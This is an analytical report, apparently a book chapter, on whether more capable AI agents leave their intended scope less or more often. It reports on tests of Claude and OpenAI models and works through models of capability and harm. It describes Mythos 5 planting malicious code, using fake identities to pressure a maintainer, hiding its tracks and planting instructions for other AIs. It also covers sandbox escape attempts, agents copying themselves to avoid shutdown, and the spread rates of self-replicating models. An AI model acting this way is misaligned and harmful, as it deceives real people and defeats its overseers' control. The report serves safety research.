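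## Older and newer models given the same test

In the conflict experiment, Anthropic compared how different models' disputes ended. Anthropic and a British government institute have also put several models through the same scenario to compare whether they go beyond their intended scope. If greater capability makes unintended propagation rarer, newer models should do better in these tests. Many do, but there are large exceptions, and capability is only one possible reason for the improvement.

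### Anthropic's rebuilt exercise

Models could solve Anthropic's rebuilt version of the package exercise only by going out of scope. An AI model acting as an auditor simulated the internet, so the models being tested could do no real damage. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Of Mythos 5's 150 runs, 82% were severely harmful, compared with 31% of Opus 5's runs and 33% of Mythos 5.1's.

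Anthropic also gave the models ordinary software tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaching the boundary of their sandbox. The table shows both sets of results, with the models listed roughly in order of release.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the rebuilt exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
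| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look much safer than Mythos 5. Compared with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, they did somewhat worse in the rebuilt exercise and much better in the sandbox test. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considers the most capable of the eight, never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the exercises. Anthropic warns that the results depend on details of the auditor and may not rank the models precisely.

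The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor actively tried to provoke misconduct. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that something around it was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. These conclusions were correct, unlike similar ones in the original incident.

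Anthropic measured biased reasoning separately, using 12 scenarios run five times with each model. An AI grader scored the results on the same 10-point scale. The seven models from Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, but its successor, Mythos 5, averaged about 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, respectively. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so the improvement was a side effect of other changes to training.

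Less biased reasoning did not always mean less harm. Opus 4.7 scored far worse than Opus 5 on this scale, yet it took severely harmful actions less often in the rebuilt exercise. Opus 5 may have had better reasons to think it was in a simulation, which would not count as bias, or Opus 4.7 may have been less able to carry out an attack.

### What Mythos 5 did to an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. It was running seven models on two simulated networks, where each model had to solve a challenge such as retrieving protected data. AISI had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had told the models not to manipulate people or use the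 internet for attacks.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through an unrelated public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code, and it tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

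None of this worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the test, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also considered the conduct severe.

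The behavior also spread between runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Agents at OpenAI had similarly used one another's discoveries.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models in none of their 44. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, and from 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs have the advantage of using the real internet, but in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the misconduct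 but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), and it was able to resume most testing.

### Replaying the attack with other models

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. Each model received a summary of the work so far, like the notes that agents use to continue a long task, and could continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Some runs included up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Across 225 runs per model, the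 models continued the attack in 42% of runs overall.

Mythos 5 kept attacking even with all 16 clarifications, though it understood them. When the researchers asked it separately, with about four in place, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

The researchers compared seven models in more detail. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, never attacked. The other six, including Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this inconsistency between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the rest.

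Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than any other model for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It most often pointed to the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5 argued worse than less capable Claude models, so a lack of general ability cannot be the reason. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to its details.

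A replay starts in the middle of another model's attack, so it measures willingness to continue an attack, which may differ from willingness to start one. The results also depend on which moment is replayed. Anthropic had replayed its own incidents with several models for one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Mythos 5 about 23%. But at the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always proceeded, while Opus 4.6, a much older model, declined about 85% of the time.

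### A hundred scenarios and eight models

AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how often models start such attacks. Each had a stated scope and began with notes describing earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
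| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

The rate for Claude models rose steeply and then fell almost to zero, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose with each release. Someone who tested only OpenAI's models would conclude that newer models are worse at staying in scope, but testing only the Claude models released since Mythos 5 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

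GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also scored zero for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, the reason in its written reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, as for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the reasons were mostly practical obstacles. In the replays, where Mythos 5 had already done much of the preparation, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack. Its zero in the hundred scenarios may therefore be due more to limited ability than to restraint.

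If so, obstacles will stop fewer models as their skills improve. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. Järviniemi and colleagues think falling practical barriers may partly explain the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models.

Differences in scoring explain some of the gap between AISI's rates and Anthropic's. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of AISI's runs, but it created a fake identity in 27%, which Anthropic would have counted as severely harmful. It also ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of the 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more room.

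### Two assessments of GPT-6 Astra

AISI first tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found rates of 0% for GPT-5.5, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% for Astra, much the same progression as in the later table. They then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with an attempted delivery fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

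In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither of the older OpenAI models did. The only possible reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. The newer model was more likely to recognise that it needed approval, but asking did little good when it took the automatic message as approval.

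In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's statement covers its alignment tests as a whole, while AISI chose a narrow situation that had already led to trouble. A model can become more obedient in general and still attack more often when it is stuck on a hacking task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

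GPT-6 Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 100% of vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, compared with 85% for Sol, and in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94%. These scores are close to the maximum, so they may understate the difference. Astra's higher scores fit the view that capability raises the attack rate, but two models from one developer can differ in many other ways.

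Fewer comparisons are available for other developers' models. Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from Google and Meta, but their own tests covered only Claude and OpenAI models. Simulations that Anthropic ran in summer 2026 included models from Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic designed them to find different kinds of misconduct, so they are less suited to estimating how common misconduct is.

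### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because nobody would get hurt. In AISI's hundred scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% may therefore be higher than its rate on the real internet. However, Souly and colleagues found that it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong. It once called a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

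A model that suspects a test of good conduct may behave well because it thinks researchers are checking. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

A rough calculation shows how much test awareness would have to explain. Let s be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, and h its attack rate in the remaining runs. Then:

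observed attack rate = (1 − s) × h

Suppose that Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5, 60% of the time, whenever it failed to recognise the test. To produce the observed attack rate of 1%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise it in 99.5%. Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if these models recognised the test almost every time, but it could easily explain part of it. If Opus 5 recognised the test in 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 10%, which is far below Mythos 5's rate but still worrying.

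Counting the suspicions that models write down may miss some, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic simulations would help with both stated and unstated suspicion, and Souly and colleagues made several improvements for this reason. But models are getting better at finding flaws in simulations, so the most capable models are also the hardest to test this way.

### Changes in training

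As in the conflict experiment, the newer models differ from the older ones in training as well as capability. Anthropic reduced biased reasoning in its copy of Mythos 5 through training alone, but training can also make models behave worse. Anthropic built a simplified replica of the Hugging Face attack and kept the hacking easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight Claude models in its comparison attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored attacked in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 26% to 52%.

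Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and behaved much worse, but Mythos 5.1 is more capable still and attacked far less than Mythos 5. Greater capability therefore looks harmful in the first comparison and helpful in the second. If Anthropic's decision to leave out some safety exercises explains much of Mythos 5's conduct, both differences largely reflect that decision rather than capability.

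### A study that would isolate capability

A developer could separate the two influences by training a smaller and a larger model on the same data, each with two amounts of safety training, and giving all four the same scenarios. The letters stand for their attack rates:

| | Less safety training | More safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | a | b |
| Larger model | c | d |

The effect of capability is c − a with less safety training and d − b with more. If the two differ, the effect of capability depends on the safety training, and it could be harmful in one column and helpful in the other. Anthropic's experiments with copies of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are closer to comparisons along a single row, since they changed the training of one model.

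The attacks would have to be easy enough for the smaller model to carry out, as in Anthropic's Hugging Face replica. Otherwise, a low attack rate could reflect a lack of skill. The researchers would also need about 350 runs per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 30% and 40%. With 150 runs per model, they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

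"The same safety training" is harder to define. A larger model may learn more from the same exercises, so identical training may not make two models equally cautious. The study would still show what happens when a developer builds a bigger model and changes nothing else, but part of the measured effect would come from better learning during safety training. Researchers could avoid this by giving one model different amounts of time to reason, which would keep its training the same but cover a much narrower range of capability.

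## Why capability can push the rate either way

Until a developer runs a study like that, the case for each answer must rest partly on argument. The two sides often appeal to the same ability. For example, an agent that understands computer networks well is better at telling whose machine it has reached, but also at breaking into that machine.

### How skill could keep programs and agents in scope

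Many escapes began as mistakes, and skilled makers should make fewer of them. Robert Morris, for example, misjudged how often his worm would return to the same machine. A maker today could simulate a worm's spread through thousands of machines before releasing it, which might reveal the kind of feedback that overwhelmed Morris's limit on repeat infections.

People leave most limits unsaid when they give instructions, so an agent may misunderstand them and go too far. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which implies a size and a budget without mentioning either. Uuk and colleagues draw on the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that an AI system is unsafe if it takes orders literally. A safer system applies common sense, or works out what the person probably wants. A less capable agent might therefore go beyond its intended scope by doing exactly what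 its instructions say.

Models have become much better at filling gaps in their instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Completing a vague task is different from respecting an unstated boundary, but both depend on inferring what someone meant.

Newer models are also better at judging evidence. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options, such as travel routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the agent could catch the lies by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%. The same skill should help an agent notice that a supposedly fictional company is real. But Mythos 5, which did best in this experiment, still treated a real package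 registry as a simulation, so a model can have the skill and fail to use it.

Skilled makers may also have less need to spread a program widely. If they have the good intelligence that Bellovin, Landau and Lin call for, they don't need to search thousands of computers for the target. Stuxnet's earliest known version, which an informant could take into the plant, had only one way of spreading.

A more capable agent may have less reason to leave its task. If OpenAI's agents had been able to solve their hardest tasks properly, many would have had little to gain from looking elsewhere. But developers tend to replace tests that have become easy, and users give harder work to better agents, so the share of tasks that agents can't solve may not fall.

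### Equal ability, unequal restraint

Ability alone doesn't determine whether an agent makes more copies of itself than it needs. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on tasks such as keeping an online service fast during a surge in demand. Nobody told the agents to replicate, but they could add copies of their own service. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten trials of this task. The Qwen model averaged 6.6 copies per trial and made more than it needed every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged two and never made too many.

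Reasoning before acting seemed to reduce excess copying. The smaller of two Qwen3 models made too many copies in five of ten trials with reasoning turned on, compared with seven with it off. The larger model did so in eight trials with reasoning on and all ten with it off. These differences are small for ten trials, but they run against the idea that more reasoning mainly gives an agent more ways to justify extra copies.

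Zhang and colleagues then added an instruction not to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also made copies in every ordinary trial, now made none. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, still made copies in all ten trials, even though it was excellent at judging how many copies the job required.

### How skill could carry them further

A more capable agent can get past obstacles that would stop a weaker one. Anthropic had groups of 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The Mythos Preview agents found 266, and the Opus 4.8 agents found 41. This was defensive work, but the same skill can find a flaw in a sandbox. A less capable model may therefore have a clean record only because it failed to get out, which may be why GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the British institute's hundred scenarios.

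Capable agents also work for longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the length of time for which agents can work on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Suppose that an agent has k separate opportunities to leave its scope during a task, and takes each with probability c. If these decisions are independent:

chance of at least one crossing = 1 − (1 − c)^k

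If decisions are independent, an agent with ten opportunities to go out of scope and a 10% chance of doing so each time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once. A more capable agent that halves the chance to 5% but takes on longer tasks with 30 opportunities has a 79% chance. Real decisions are probably not independent, since an agent that has refused once may keep refusing, so the effect of longer tasks could be smaller.

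An agent that reasons better might also make better excuses for its actions. Mythos 5 does not fit this pattern well, because the British researchers found that its arguments for thinking a real person was simulated were worse than those of less capable Claude models. Perhaps a weak argument is enough when the conclusion lets an agent finish its task. A good argument could still be more dangerous, because it might also convince a person or an AI monitor checking the agent's work.

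Narrow goals can make this worse. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when told to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective" in some test environments, Opus 4.6 appeared more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants than earlier models from Anthropic and other developers.

Finally, people give capable agents more work and more access. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Unless checking has sped up as much, people have less time to examine each change. Uuk and colleagues write that giving a system more freedom to interpret requests reduces the harm from taking them literally but makes its behaviour harder to predict and control. The total number of accidents may rise even if users are right to trust a better agent with more.

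### The argument that most goals reward resources

The most general argument against containment comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. It has three steps:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power or access, and harder to achieve after a shutdown.
2. An agent that plans well will notice this, whatever its goal is.
3. Unless something in its goals or circumstances weighs against it, the agent will gather resources and try to keep running.

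An agent doesn't need a malicious goal to have a reason to copy itself. One whose only goal is to prove theorems could use more computers, and a copy elsewhere would protect its work from a shutdown. A more capable agent is more likely to see these advantages and to succeed in acting on them.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves to a device they could already access, and 11 succeeded at least once. Success rose from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 70% for one with 123 billion. In a separate scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that a human intended to shut it down. In some cases the agent copied itself to survive, although nobody had told it to.

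In a post on his website, Xudong Pan also presents Omohundro and Bostrom's idea as a trigger for self-replication. If he is right, unwanted copying should become more likely as agents gain autonomy, because an agent that works unsupervised for days has more chances to foresee a shutdown and more time to respond.

Many assigned goals are limited, which weakens the general argument. An agent that has to retrieve one piece of hidden text gains nothing from extra computers once it has the text. Acquiring resources also has drawbacks, including the risk that somebody notices. And developers don't choose goals at random. If training makes an agent care about staying within its authority, taking someone else's computer defeats one of its own goals.

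A defender of the argument can reply that even when a task is limited, resources are useful to the agent until it finishes. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to help it publish its package, and OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a download service while looking for ways to pass their test. Both cases fit a modest version of the argument, in which agents gather what the current task seems to require, but neither shows an agent gathering resources for their own sake.

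Uuk and colleagues think existing tests don't disprove the stronger version, because the behaviour may appear only at higher levels of capability. That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, since a believer can explain any reassuring result by saying the model wasn't capable enough.

### Systematic and erratic failures

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent pursues its goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail in a consistent way. They generally ran each question at least 30 times and divided the model's error into two parts:

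error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A value of zero means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of one means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more erratic its failures became. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models tended to fail more erratically, though this trend was noisy. The researchers therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues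 a wrong goal.

Their measure also works for scope. Score a run as 1 if the agent goes out of scope and 0 if it stays within it, with 0 always correct. If the agent crosses with probability p in a particular scenario, then:

bias² = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

Mythos 5's rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise was 82%. At that rate, incoherence is only 18%, so the failure is mostly systematic. If the rate were 1%, incoherence would be 99%.

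An average over many scenarios can hide this difference. Suppose a model goes out of scope in 1% of runs across 100 scenarios. It might do so 1% of the time in each scenario, or every time in one scenario and never in the other 99. If its failures are spread across scenarios, a second copy checking the first would probably catch most of them. If they all occur in one scenario, the second copy would probably make the same mistake, and a thousand agents in that scenario would all go out of scope.

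Erratic failures can still do a lot of harm, partly because a self-spreading program has to escape only once. Averaging several attempts makes answers to test questions more reliable, but Hägele and colleagues note that an agent often can't undo an action in the real world and try again.

Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe there were no serious mistakes in what training rewarded. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, systematic error will make up most of the error as models improve. OpenAI found one such case, in which training had reinforced unauthorised messages between its agents. So their results are evidence against the idea that a capable agent will always consistently pursue some goal of its own, but they don't rule out consistent misconduct that a developer has accidentally rewarded.

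### A model of the number of events

The arguments on each side are easier to compare in a simple model:

events = tasks × share that meet a boundary × chance of crossing it

In some tasks, the agent reaches a point where it could leave its intended scope and has some reason to. Better judgement and obedience make it less likely to do so. Longer tasks and wider access increase the share of tasks that reach such a point, and greater usefulness increases the number of tasks. More skill at getting past obstacles can increase both the share of tasks that reach such a point and the chance that the agent then leaves its scope.

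Here is an invented example:

| | Earlier agents | Later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share that meet a boundary | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Tasks that meet a boundary | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of crossing | 80% | 30% |
| Events | 800 | 6,000 |
| Events per task | 0.08% | 0.06% |

The rate per task falls by a quarter, while the number of events rises to 7.5 times its earlier level. Other things being equal, the later agent is the better choice for a single task, but a company whose servers an agent might spread to faces more risk than before.

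The total would stay at 800 if the chance of crossing fell to 4%. Operators could instead leave that chance at 30% and use better isolation to reduce the share of tasks that meet a boundary from 0.2% to about 0.027%. They could also combine the two, since a 10% chance of crossing and a 0.08% share would also give 800 events.

The doubled share in the example could come from longer tasks alone. If every hour of work has a 0.01% chance of meeting a boundary, a 10-hour task meets at least one about 0.1% of the time and a 20-hour task about 0.2%. But the average task people assign may grow much more slowly than the longest task an agent can complete.

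The three factors also affect one another. If agents become less likely to cross a boundary, people have good reason to give them more tasks and more access, so improving one factor can raise the other two. How strongly people respond is a central point in the disagreement.

Harm also depends on how many systems each event reaches. If the earlier events reached 15 systems each, as Mythos 5's package did, 800 events would reach 12,000 systems. The 6,000 later events would reach the same total if they averaged only two systems each.

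This kind of average could easily mislead. Suppose that 5,999 of the later events reached two systems each and one reached 100,000, about the number of computers that Symantec found infected with Stuxnet. That one event would account for 89% of the systems reached. Years of small incidents would therefore be a poor guide to total harm if one rare event could spread by itself.

### How far one crossing could reach

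In 2026 two groups tested whether AI models could spread copies of a model from one machine to another. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Palisade told each model to break into a prepared machine and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they installed a Qwen model.

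Air and colleagues left refusals out of their success rates because they wanted to measure ability. The last column of this table counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Succeeded, excluding refusals | Succeeded, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
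| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

Models can become more capable with or without becoming more likely to refuse. Ability rose sharply in both model families in less than a year. OpenAI's models also became much more likely to refuse, which more than halved GPT-5.4's overall success rate. Opus 4.6 refused slightly less often than Opus 4.5, and its overall success rate was about five times as high.

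Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run, succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from its starting machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, before researchers stopped it. The larger Qwen3.5-122B was less reliable over several steps, with success rates of 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those rates are independent, about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed on all three.

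Whether such copies would multiply depends on how many targets each one could try:

new copies per copy = success rate × targets tried

As with Stuxnet, the number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to try at least four targets, and at 6% at least 17. The success rate would probably be lower on real machines, so each copy would have to try more targets.

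Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes Anthropic's own tests, published in October. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but not complete the whole process. Anthropic estimated that a small model might match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

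It also expected such a program to spread slowly, with infected devices doubling every few days. At one doubling every three days, a thousandfold increase would take about a month. WannaCry, which doubled every 1.2 hours, would have taken about 12 hours. The slower spread would give defenders more time to respond, but ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that there would be "no centralized point to shut off".

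These tests were much easier than attacking a well-run company. Each of Palisade's targets had one simple flaw and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that many such test environments were "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring might make the results look far less frightening. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected similarly to Anthropic's tests, pointing out that the target machines required no login, that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, and that the researchers instructed them to spread. The figures therefore show what the models could do under favourable conditions, but do not measure how often an agent would choose to try.

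A model's size also limits its ability to spread. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too much computing power. Experts also told Live Science that moving such large files around a monitored network would attract attention. The most capable models may therefore be the best at getting into other systems but among the least able to run on them. A small model that anyone can download is easier to move, and no developer can switch it off centrally. As small models improve, they could become skilled enough to spread while still being small enough to run on ordinary devices.

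### Which causes capability can cure

The historical and recent cases had different causes, and greater capability would help with some causes much more than others. Several cases had more than one cause, so the table lists each case under the cause that seems most important.

| Cause | Main cases | Would greater capability help? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty limit | Xerox PARC worm, Morris worm, NotPetya | Often, if the maker wants the limit to work |
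| A loosened limit | Stuxnet | Only if it gives the maker a narrower route to the target |
| No limit | WannaCry, Shai-Hulud | No |
| A limit never stated | Opus 4.7's intrusion, the agents on a shared server | Partly |
| A limit reasoned away | Mythos 5's package, the attack on Hugging Face | Not by itself |

**A faulty limit** is the easiest problem for a skilled maker to fix, as Shoch and Hupp did at PARC. But if the limit in Morris's worm had worked, the worm would have done far less damage to each machine and might have reached more machines before anyone noticed it. NotPetya's makers were already skilled, so more skill would have helped only if they had cared enough to use it.

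**A loosened limit** is a choice. Stuxnet's makers could write precise rules but still gave it more ways to spread. Better intelligence about the target might have made the extra spread unnecessary, though greater skill may also have been what let them work without an informant.

**When a maker doesn't want to limit how far a program spreads**, more capability mostly helps it spread further. Skill also eliminates some mistakes that protect victims, so a more competent team might have removed WannaCry's kill switch.

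Capability can help most when nobody has stated a limit, because a capable agent can infer what its operator would want. Opus 4.7 could do this when researchers questioned it, but it rarely raised the matter itself. A plain prohibition stopped its attacks on the real company, and one sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attempted attacks in the British tests. For now, a sentence from the operator may help more than a better model. But operators can't state every limit, because an operator who doesn't know that a test is connected to the internet may also not know which outside systems to worry about.

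**When an agent argues itself out of following a limit**, better understanding may not help much, because the agent has often understood the limit already, as Mythos 5 and some of OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic makes a similar point about its experiments on trust between agents. The models knew in the abstract that a source can have its own motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Anthropic's retrained copy of Mythos 5 suggests that training can change such a disposition.

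The mix of causes may change as makers and operators improve. When an operator states a limit clearly, an agent that would have crossed it out of ignorance will usually stop. The agents that still cross it will more often have understood the limit and found a reason to ignore it. The total number of cases could fall a long way, but making models more capable would do less to prevent those that remain.
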